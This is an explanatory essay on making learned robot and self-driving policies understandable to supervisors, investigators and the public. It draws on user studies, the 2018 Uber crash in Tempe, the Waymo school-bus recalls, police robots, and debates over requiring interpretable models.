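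In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play. Every two minutes the researchers blanked the screen and asked what was happening, how the robot made decisions and what it would do next. The explanations didn't help people perceive the situation, which they could already see on screen. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions.

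In the second experiment, another 30 people built the house with the robot, and the trees seemed less useful than in the first. The 13 less skilled players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees did not make them faster. The 17 skilled players took longer when they had an explanation, and also when the display included the robot's prediction of what they were doing as well as its own rules. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as skilled players expected, so reading about its behavior took more time than it saved.

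These groups are small, and the researchers divided players by skill only after seeing how fast they built the house alone. The robot was also designed to be helpful, whereas a safety driver is there for the rare moments when the robot is about to do something harmful. An explanation that takes a little time on every trip could still be worthwhile if it helps at those moments. The experiment couldn't measure that benefit, but it does show that a display that helps people answer questions can slow them down when they have a task to do.

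For the car in the rain, a short phrase such as "slowing for possible stopped vehicle" would probably be enough. It is easier to use in time than a longer explanation, and a driver who reads it is less likely to press the accelerator. The driver doesn't need to know how the radar works. But the same phrase could appear when the car detects a vehicle that isn't there, and the driver would then be less likely to correct the mistake.

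Cretch and colleagues report that researchers recommend clearer displays, supported by sounds and vibration, and cameras or steering-wheel sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention. They also list education and training as possible solutions. George Nasser, who led the Macquarie experiment, doubts that it is realistic to expect car buyers to train, and prefers simple displays that continuously show the system's status and limits. Hospitals and police forces can rely on training more than car makers can, because they can require their staff to train before using a robot.

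### Asking a policy when it does something

After a shift or an incident, a supervisor has time to ask questions such as "when do you slow down?" Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017) describes a way to answer them from a log of the robot's behaviour. Engineers define simple true-or-false statements about the robot's situation, each with a phrase in ordinary language. A program then finds every logged state in which the robot slowed, describes each with these statements, and looks for the shortest combination that covers those states and excludes the others.

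Suppose a delivery robot's log contains three kinds of situation but not a fourth:

| Person near | Ground wet | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Slows |
| No | Yes | Slows |
| No | No | Keeps its speed |
| Yes | Yes | No record |

The shortest answer to when the robot slows is "I slow when a person is near or the ground is wet." This also covers a person on wet ground, although nobody has seen what the robot does then. A longer answer, limited to the evidence, would say that the robot slows for a person on dry ground, or on wet ground with nobody near. The longer answer is better for a safety review. If the program gives the short one, it should at least mark the combinations nobody has observed.

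The answer can also be wrong about situations in the log if the statements leave out what the policy responds to. If a robot slows beside red shopfronts but no statement mentions shopfronts, the answer will give some other reason for slowing. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) measured a related problem. It builds on CAPS, an earlier method that groups similar states from a robot's log, labels each group in English using statements the user supplies, and draws arrows for the robot's actions. *xSRL* adds estimates of reward and risk to this map.

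The map correctly predicted what a simulated robot did while navigating around obstacles in 63.4% of cases under normal conditions and 42.8% when an attack forced the robot into bad actions. For robots with an added safety mechanism, the figure was only 32% to 34%. A driver who has only a doubtful answer can't check it against the log, as a reviewer can.

### When trust rises and judgement doesn't

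People tend to like robots that explain themselves, even when the explanations don't help. In the Minecraft experiment, both skilled and less skilled players rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its decision trees, although the trees made neither group faster. Huang and colleagues found that people who had seen a policy's critical states were less inclined to take control from it, whether it was the better or the worse of the two policies tested. But people also responded more differently to the two policies, so their judgement improved along with their trust. The researchers could separate these effects only because they compared two policies.

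People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have judged a policy correctly. Shefin and colleagues asked 270 people to compare a vulnerable robot with a protected one and pick the safer. With one protection method and explanations limited to single moments, only 40% chose correctly, fewer than expected from guessing, yet the reported share of highly confident answers was 52.6%. With another protection method and the full map, 83% chose correctly, but that share was only 44%.

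An explanation can also become more popular without containing any more information. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, asked 228 people to rate how useful a robot's explanations were. In one scene, a robot explained that it had moved right because that action had a Q-value of 0.621, or because it had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. People without expertise preferred probabilities to Q-values. One of the methods the researchers used to estimate the probability was

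probability ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

where R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. If R is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives exactly 89.7%. The two explanations therefore appear to contain the same number in different forms. The second is certainly easier to understand, but it sounds like a measured success rate, and a supervisor might rely on it as one. The participants never had to predict or correct the robot, so their ratings can't show whether either version would help them do so.

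The most direct remedy is to let trainees discover their own mistakes. They can predict what the robot will do before they see it act, as trainees did in Narayan's lessons. Earlier experiments that Narayan cites found that feedback on such predictions improved later ones. The lessons should include cases where the robot fails and cases where its explanation is false, which the online study of CW-Net left out. Monitoring a driver's eyes and hands can help with inattention, but a driver who watches the road closely may still trust the car too much.

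### How to test an explanation

A good test measures whether people can predict the robot's next action and whether they intervene at the right moments. To test prediction, researchers can stop a recording just before a decision, as in the first Minecraft experiment, and ask participants what the robot will do. They should score the answers against what the robot did, because if they score them against the explanation, participants can do well by learning an inaccurate explanation.

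The choice of scenes matters as much as the scoring. If a car carries on in 95 of 100 scenes, someone who always answers "it will carry on" is right 95% of the time without understanding the policy. The test should therefore have a similar number of scenes for each action, and many in which the robot does something a person would not. All the scenes must be new to the participants, who could otherwise answer from memory.

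Intervention needs two measurements, because someone who takes over constantly will catch every failure. Suppose supervisors face ten situations the robot can't handle and ten that it can, with these invented results:

| | Takes over when the robot would fail | Takes over when the robot would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
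| With a useful explanation | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The persuasive explanation makes people less willing to intervene. They make fewer needless takeovers but miss two more failures than before, and the difference between the two columns stays at three situations, as it was without an explanation. A satisfaction survey would probably still favour this explanation. The useful explanation raises the difference to seven because people can better tell what the robot can and can't do.

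The test also needs realistic timing. An intervention that comes after the collision should count as a miss, and researchers should record the full range of reaction times, because the slowest supervisors are the most likely to intervene too late. A police pilot who will oversee four drones should take the test with four. Stopping the robot to ask questions interrupts the work and can change how people perform, so Paleja and colleagues measured understanding and teamwork in separate experiments. According to Habibian and colleagues, measuring a person's practical understanding of a robot in real time is an open problem.

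The participants in all these experiments were drivers, game players or volunteers, and none of them supervised a surgical robot. Operating-room staff work under different pressures and know far more about their task than an online volunteer knows about Pong, so a hospital would need to test its own people. For SRT-H, the gallbladder policy, researchers could play a recording of an operation until just before a clip closes. They would ask the surgeon where the clip will go and whether to correct the robot, both with and without the robot's stated instruction on the screen. Some recordings would have to show the instrument moving towards the wrong duct even though the instruction is correct.

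## Explaining a decision to investigators and the public

Suppose a van runs into the back of the car that slowed to 25 km/h in the rain, and the van's passenger breaks a wrist. A crash investigator will want to know what happened and why. The passenger will want the car's braking explained in terms she can contest, perhaps in court. The city will want to know whether the fleet's other cars will do the same the next time it rains.

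A single explanation rarely satisfies investigators, passengers and the city. "The car slowed because its radar detected a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead" is useful to an investigator who can check the radar record, but a passenger can't contest it without the same record. The city needs a global account, which explains how the policy behaves across many situations.

### What has to be on record

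The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), holds as a principle that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He lists five groups who might ask: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and wider society. The user of a care robot should be able to ask why it just did something and get an answer they can understand. A certifier needs technical details and verified test results. An investigator needs a log like that of an aircraft's flight data recorder, and Winfield argues that operating an autonomous system without one should be illegal.

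Winfield was also working on IEEE P7001, the draft that became the IEEE 7001 standard. It was meant to define measurable levels of transparency for each group, so that an assessor could check a robot against them. For investigators, a low level might require a log of the robot's movements, and a higher level might require a log of its predictions of what people would do. A city could then require a certain level in a contract without specifying a technology, but it would also have to name the group, since a robot that is transparent to its engineers may not be transparent to others.

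The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since drawn up a more concrete list. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it told Waymo what to supply for incidents in which its cars had passed stopped school buses. The list includes:

- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it;
- a synchronised rendering of the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and everyone's speed;
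- the software version, and video of any help from remote staff;
- a brief explanation of the car's decision, with extra views of perception and planning wherever its behaviour is "not fully interpretable" from the video.

A company that doesn't respond risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The company writes the brief explanation afterwards, so an investigator should test it by rerunning the recorded scene with details changed. This works only if the company has kept the sensor data and the exact software the car was running, because an updated car may behave differently in the same scene.

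### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

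| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
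| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions. In an invented example, an object is 6 metres to the side of the car's path, and one second later it is 4.6 metres to the side. From both positions, the software can calculate that the object is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. It can't calculate a speed from the second position alone. After a label change, Uber's software predicted that the object would stay where it was or follow its lane as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

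After the car detected the danger, another rule delayed braking. The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a rate of change in deceleration of more than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and gave her a chance to take over. Uber added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking fully. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

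A rough calculation shows when the car would have needed a correct prediction. If its speed is v, its braking limit is a and its limit on the change in braking is j, it reaches full braking after t = a/j seconds, and

stopping distance = vt − jt³/6 + (v − jt²/2)² / 2a

At 20 metres per second, a car braking within Uber's limits takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 42 metres to stop. NTSB put the car about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, so it was 42 metres away at about 2.3 seconds. Until then, it could have stopped without exceeding its normal limits, and the one-second delay would never have applied. But its software did not place the woman even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

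A recorder that stored only speed, steering and braking would have missed nearly all of this. It would have shown a car that barely slowed and an operator who turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. With the internal record, it could also identify Uber's contributions, including poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators.

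The NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash and depended on Uber for much of the evidence. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The group that examined the automation included Uber's chief of staff for the project and an adviser from Volvo, which built the car. Investigators need help from people who know the software, but getting that help leaves them reliant on the company whose system they are examining.

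In a shorter account for the public, Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) reported that the car couldn't anticipate the actions of jaywalkers. This is nearly right. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. A city that knew only the shorter account might have asked for a rule about jaywalkers, when the more general fault was that the software didn't retain objects' earlier positions.

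US law bars the use of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages. An injured person or bereaved family who sues therefore needs access to the underlying records, or an explanation from someone else, even when the official explanation is thorough.

A readable rule would have helped only if somebody had examined it before the crash. Uber could state its rules for path prediction and braking in plain words, and it changed both afterward. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, and braked up to its limit even if this could only make a collision less severe. A reviewer who had read the original path prediction rule could have asked what would happen to an object whose label kept changing, and tested the car with a person pushing a bicycle. The timeline doesn't show why the label kept changing, and neither rule could have explained that.

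### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after media reports that a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around the front of a bus while children were getting off. Waymo first said that the car had approached from an angle where it couldn't see the lights or the stop sign (ConsumerAffairs, *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*). This may well be true of that incident, but it can't explain why other Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on.

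Waymo explained those cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December 2025. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting for a bus, a car could conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way. In simplified form, the rules and the repair look like this:

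| Bus signals active | Car judges that it is in the way | Before the update | Intended after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stays | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | May drive on | Stays |
| No | Yes | May drive on | May drive on |

A reviewer with this table could have spotted the conflict in the second row and asked which rule takes priority, but the table would not have shown how often the conflict would arise. Waymo reports that the feature was already present but the fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The new predictions made the cars decide that they were in the way. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to rerun old encounters with school buses on the new software, even though nobody had changed the rule about buses.

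This explanation came much sooner than the one in Tempe. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, its engineers identified the cause in October, and it updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall report followed 79 days after that first case. Schoolchildren and their parents had the most reason to want an explanation, but recall rules are designed to inform vehicle owners. Waymo owns all 3,067 of the cars concerned, so it had no other owners to notify.

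The explanation was also only partial. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. The Austin school district reported 19 incidents in a letter that NHTSA quoted when it asked Waymo whether it would suspend service. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, the published explanation did not cover at least seven of the district's incidents.

The district wanted to know what the cars would do next. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district counted five violations after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place, though Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to a district official cited in CBS News' *U.S. expands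 investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In early December the two sides spent four hours testing two Waymo cars with seven buses of different makes, and more violations followed.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

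A bystander's video of this incident would have looked just like the fault Waymo described in its recall, even though a human had supplied the wrong answer. A perfect rule about school buses would not have prevented the incident, because the car applied the rule to false information, but a readable rule about remote staff might have. For example, the rule could require a car that detects possible flashing red lights to stay stopped until the bus has pulled away, regardless of what remote staff say. A car following that rule might, however, wait behind a parked bus for an hour.

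Some of the debate was about whether the violations were unusually frequent. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), a senior school district police officer said that Waymo's 24 violations were few beside the more than 7,000 by all vehicles, but that about 98% of people who received one citation did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is unfair in one way, because a company with many cars meets far more buses than one driver does. The comparison still shows why explanation matters, because a fined driver can change on their own, whereas a fleet repeats a fault until engineers find its cause.

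At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Ted Cruz asked how Waymo would protect children on school buses. Its chief safety officer replied, as quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics In Front Of* (2026), that the company was evaluating every event and developing fixes. The reply described a process but not how the cars would behave. A city could have checked a statement such as "our cars stay stopped until the arm is in and the lights are off, and here is how often they failed to last month."

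After a power cut on 20 December, Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes wait for remote staff to confirm that they can proceed. This rule is clear, but knowing it would not have been enough to predict what happened that evening, when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 80 arrive, for example, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. A city therefore also needs to know what happens when hundreds of cars follow a rule at once.

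Investigators have not officially determined the cause of the later school-bus violations. NHTSA began a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. This doesn't prove that the update failed, since the period before it was only about eight weeks and the period after it was much longer. To compare the two periods, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and it had asked Waymo for the number of encounters in 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may also be some time away.

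### When police act on a robot's output

It isn't clear which decisions by today's police drones, if any, come from a learned policy. For now, the more likely problem is that a machine flags someone and an officer acts on it. *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) mentions the security robot Knightscope, which it says decides whether a person poses a threat. The paper gives no details of how the robot does this, and the example is nearly ten years old.

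Police generally need grounds specific to a person before they stop or search them, and any force they use has to respond to what that person is doing at the time. A prediction about a group doesn't meet this standard. Suppose a patrol robot flags 100 people for lingering near closed shops at night, and ten of them are about to break in. The same one-in-ten figure applies to everyone flagged, and the 90 innocent people can't rebut it, because it may be accurate and doesn't describe what any particular person did. If the robot's reason is "you tried three door handles", a person can dispute it by pointing to the video, or explain it by showing that they have a key.

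The officer also needs the reason before acting. A crash investigator can take months to reconstruct a decision, but a later explanation cannot undo a search or an injury. An officer who receives only "threat score 0.83" has no reason to assess or to give the person being stopped. If the robot instead sends the clip of someone trying the handles, the officer can judge it and, if necessary, defend the decision later. The stop would then no longer depend on the robot's policy, which might still be opaque.

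If a police robot watches one district more closely because of biased police records, it will unfairly record people there more often for the same behaviour. A counterfactual test could check for part of this bias by giving the policy the same movements on a different street or by a different person and comparing the alerts. Someone stopped on a pavement can't run such a test, so the police force or an independent body would have to.

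Credit law is a model for explaining a decision to the person it affects. Wachter and colleagues point out that US lenders have long had to tell consumers the reasons for an adverse decision, including one based on automated scoring. A rejected applicant who learns that the lender counted a debt twice can correct the record. This approach suits a robot's decision to put someone on a watch list better than a decision to stop them, because there is still time to correct the list.

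European data-protection law gives people only a limited right to an explanation of an automated decision. According to Wachter and colleagues, the "right to explanation" appears only in a nonbinding part of the General Data Protection Regulation, and the binding right to information about the logic involved probably requires only a general overview of the system. The safeguards also cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a guard approves each of a security robot's alerts, even without looking closely, the decision may no longer count as solely automated, and the person flagged could have fewer rights as a result. Separate EU rules govern most police use of personal data, and the EU's AI Act has since added its own right to explanation.

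A police force can give reasons for a robot's decision only if it can get them from the supplier. The NTSB has legal powers and specialist staff, and it still relied on Uber to play back the data from the Tempe crash. A local force without those powers or staff might have to tell a court that the manufacturer holds the log, or that the software has changed since. It would be much safer for the purchase contract to require access to the logs, a copy of each software version, and the right to have the robot tested independently.

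### Trade secrets and gaming

The documents on both road cases suggest that a useful explanation of a robot's decisions need not reveal much about how the robot works, which a company may want to keep from competitors. Waymo stated the cause of its recall in a few sentences, without code or training data. The NTSB published more about Uber's software, including how it predicted paths, but it could hardly have explained the crash in less detail.

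The objection is stronger for trained networks, maps and driving data, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. The public seldom needs to see these, and a regulator can examine them in confidence. An outside tester can also learn a lot by running the policy on scenes they choose. Wachter and colleagues also recommend more work on certification and auditing that don't require a fully interpretable system, though they leave open whether testing only inputs and outputs would satisfy the law.

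Secrecy can extend well beyond designs. In a notice about cameras in Ford vehicles, NHTSA refers to "a redacted number of related failures", so readers can't tell how many times the repair failed. The role of remote staff has also been hard for outsiders to see, and School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how self-driving companies use them. A city needs to know about failure counts and human interventions to judge the service, so it makes sense for someone other than the company to decide whether they are secret.

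Another objection is that people will exploit a rule once they know it. Pedestrians who know that a robotaxi always yields may step in front of it, and a burglar who knows a robot's route can avoid it. This matters little for many safety rules. Nobody gains much by knowing that a car waits for school buses, and anyone who watches the car for an afternoon can learn that it yields to pedestrians.

Rules for detecting crime are more vulnerable to evasion. If a robot raises an alert after someone has stood by a shop for ten minutes, people who know this will leave after nine. The police force could publish that lingering is one of the grounds for an alert, keep the exact time confidential, and still tell each person it stops what the robot observed. Over many stops, people may work out the threshold anyway, so the force would have to change it occasionally or accept that some people will evade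 it.

The police can publish how a patrol robot chooses its routes without publishing the schedule. Suppose the robot chooses between two streets at random every night, with equal probability. A burglar who knows this still can't predict which street it will patrol tonight. Residents can check the claim afterwards by counting patrols. Over 200 nights, each street should get between about 86 and 114, with 95% probability. If one street got 150, the police would have to explain why.

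## Whether readable rules should be required before deployment

A city that has to count a patrol robot's routes to check its operator's claims might prefer to refuse, before deployment, any robot whose decision rules nobody can read. Proposals for such a requirement sound alike but would forbid very different things. As of late 2026, the laws that apply to robots mostly require something other than readable rules.

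### What Rudin's proposals would forbid

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed when there ..." that performs equally well. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising.

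Her weaker proposal would allow black boxes but require any company that introduces one to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The company would have to try those methods first, and buyers could then see how much performance they gain by accepting an opaque model.

The stronger proposal would bar a company from deploying an opaque policy if the best interpretable policy performs at least as well. The weaker one would only require the company to publish the performance of both.

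Comparing the safety of a readable policy and an opaque one requires estimating both failure rates from a limited number of trials. Suppose two driving policies each cover 10 million miles, and the opaque one has 40 crashes while the readable one has 50. Two equally safe policies would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. These results can't prove that the opaque policy is safer or that the readable one is just as safe, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A mandate for readable rules will keep the opaque policy off the road if the company has the burden, but not if the regulator does. Rudin would put it on the company.

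The stronger proposal also gives companies a reason not to look for a good interpretable policy, because finding one would make their own product illegal. Outside researchers could look instead, but for a self-driving car they would need the company's driving data and simulator. The weaker proposal at least makes companies try, although they could try half-heartedly and report a poor result.

Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from secrecy and that an overly broad mandate could reduce their participation. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing the model to the public. This might work for a short list of rules that a court can use for years. A lump sum suits a driving policy less well because the policy needs constant updates and expensive data.

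### The human standard of explanation

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) make the weaker recommendation that, for now, an AI system should have to explain a decision whenever the law would require a human to explain it. In their view, society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about a mistake would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. All three conditions hold when a car slows to 25 km/h on an apparently empty street and is then hit by a van, but usually only the first holds when a car slows for a red light.

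A useful explanation identifies the main factors in a decision, shows whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or explains why two similar cases had different outcomes. A separate program can often produce such explanations by running counterfactual tests, so the policy can stay opaque and the company can keep its design secret. An explanation is locally faithful if it correctly predicts the policy's action for a given input and for small changes to that input. A regulator could measure how often this holds and require it in, say, 95% of cases.

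Rudin doesn't think such explanations are good enough. An explanation program that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which. Even when it agrees, it can be using different factors from the model. In her example, a model predicts arrests from people's age and criminal history. An explanation program that used race instead could reproduce many of the predictions, because race is correlated with both, but it would wrongly give race as the reason. To catch this, a tester would have to change a person's race in the data while keeping their age and criminal history the same.

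The disagreement is partly about when the explanation is needed. An explanation of one action can be enough after a crash, but someone deciding whether to approve a fleet needs more. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' standard is therefore better suited to courts than to licensing.

Even this standard requires work before deployment. A doctor can first give reasons for a decision when a patient sues, but a robot's maker can explain the robot's decision only if engineers stored its inputs and prepared the explanation program in advance to use terms such as "cyclist" or "wet road". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise calls explainability "a central requirement" and recommends explicit requirements for testability, so that engineers can diagnose a system's behaviour.

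Some legal scholars argue that EU law should make explainability a design requirement for autonomous vehicles, which would affect certification and liability. Such a law could still permit an opaque policy if it came with a good explanation program. Tomov, an engineer at Motional, writes that as regulators ask for more transparency, technology like CW-Net could go from research to "a requirement". This is a prediction rather than a proposal, and Motional helped develop CW-Net. A rule that named a particular technique would discourage better ones.

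### Whether the evidence carries over to robots that see

Rudin's case for a mandate depends on her claim that interpretable models often perform as well as opaque ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules, based on age, previous offences and optionally sex, had similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida.

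In another project, Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and retraining. Rudin has also worked on healthcare and finance, and reports that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box.

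None of these applications involved a robot, and most of the evidence concerns structured data, in which each column already has a meaning. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. A planner that receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds is fairly similar to her examples, and small decision trees have matched large networks at simulated driving. A policy that works directly from camera images is much less similar to her examples.

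Prediction also differs from control. Whether someone will be arrested within two years depends on many things that court records don't contain. This probably limits all models to about the same accuracy, and a simple model can reach that limit. What a car should do at a junction depends mostly on things its sensors can detect, so a more complex model has more room to outperform a simple one.

A robot also acts many times in a row, so small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose one policy makes the right choice 99.9% of the time and another 99.8%. Over 500 independent choices, the first has a 61% chance of making no mistakes and the second only 37%. Robots can often recover from a mistake, which makes the practical difference smaller, but an accuracy gap that hardly matters for isolated predictions can still matter a great deal when a robot is driving on a road.

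However, tests can make opaque models look better than they are. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. This shortcut would have raised the network's score on images from the same hospitals, but the network could have failed at a hospital with other equipment. When a developer claims that a readable model would be less accurate, some of the opaque model's advantage may come from such shortcuts. This applies to robots' camera images at least as much as to court records.

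The reach of the stronger mandate depends mainly on what counts as interpretable, so if legislators left that definition to the courts, the courts would largely decide which systems the mandate affected. Rudin prefers a broad definition that varies by field. If a layer of named concepts is enough, the mandate might bar the planner that Motional started from, since adding CW-Net barely changed its driving scores. But CW-Net's concept names were often wrong, and its perception and path generation stayed opaque. If the law required readable rules from the sensors to the action, the mandate would have little effect on camera-based driving, because nobody has shown that such a policy performs as well as an opaque one.

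### Objections to a mandate

Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still debate how lithium steadies mood. Clinical trials showed that these drugs helped, and few patients would have wanted to wait for researchers to explain how they worked. By the same reasoning, a surgical robot with excellent results shouldn't need readable rules before it is deployed.

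The comparison with drugs is fair for a policy that stays fixed and has passed a randomised trial in the kind of operation surgeons will use it for. Most learned policies do not meet these conditions. Every tablet of a drug is the same, whereas a policy chooses among many actions, sometimes in situations the trial never included, and its maker may retrain it a month later. The comparison also depends on tr
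ial evidence, and the AI Clinician, for example, still has no published randomised result.

Another objection is that explanations can mislead. If the law demands an explanation, a company can attach one that sounds convincing, and a surgeon or driver may trust the robot more without understanding it better. In one of the experiments on judging robots, people given explanations chose the safer robot less often than chance.

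This is a good argument against a legal duty to provide just any explanation, but a much weaker one against requiring readable rules, which are the policy itself rather than an approximation of it. Rudin shares the worry, and points out that European data-protection law leaves it unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. But readable rules can also be unsafe, as one of the four-leaf trees for motorway driving showed, so a mandate would also have to require independent review.

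Critics also argue that requiring readable rules sets a double standard. People cannot write down the rules by which they drive and are often wrong about their own reasons, but we still license them after a short test. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more from a machine, especially one that crashes less often.

There are reasons to treat human drivers and learned driving policies differently. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, whereas the 3,067 cars in Waymo's school-bus recall all had the same fault at the same time. An examiner who sees a learner stop for a child can assume that the learner would also stop for a child in a Halloween costume, because people see the world in much the same way. No one can assume that of a neural network without testing it. But these are reasons for stricter checks, and better testing might serve that purpose as well as readable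 rules would.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that machines can meet some demands that people can't. Engineers can rerun a machine's decision exactly, and the machine's account of it isn't distorted by a wish to please a boss or a jury. The researchers accept that society may later want a different standard for AI.

Their comparison with medicine suggests that a regulator could ask for less explanation as a fleet of robots builds up a good record. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly don't, because their risk of error is lower and their time is more valuable. However, every software update makes a fleet partly inexperienced again, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

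The last objection is cost. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a general duty to explain could disadvantage small companies and push developers towards methods that are easy to explain but work less well. Rudin replies that, in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably right for a large robotaxi company, but it doesn't answer the objection if the readable policy is also more dangerous, because other road users would then bear the added risk.

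### When readability is worth extra crashes

An invented example can make this trade-off concrete. A company has two planners, and the readable one would cause 20 more crashes over 100 million miles than the opaque one. The opaque planner may contain a hidden fault that would cause 300 crashes over the same distance, and a reviewer of the readable planner would have found and removed it. Readability is worth the extra crashes only if the chance of such a fault is more than

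20 / 300 = 6.7%

Reviewers don't find everything, and other tests might have found the fault anyway. Let c be the number of extra crashes, L the number the fault would cause, and d the additional chance of preventing the fault because the rules are readable. Readability is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault, p, satisfies

p > c / (d × L)

| Assumption | d | Chance of a fault must exceed |
|---|---|---|
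| Reviewers would always find the fault, and nothing else would | 1.0 | 6.7% |
| Reviewers would find it half the time, and nothing else would | 0.5 | 13.3% |
| Reviewers would raise the chance of finding it from 50% to 80% | 0.3 | 22.2% |

A company gains less from readability when its other tests are better, and more when it updates its software often. If it releases five versions over the 100 million miles, and each has an independent 2% chance of introducing a 300-crash fault, the chance of at least one such fault is 9.6%. That risk would justify the readable planner in the first case but not in the other two.

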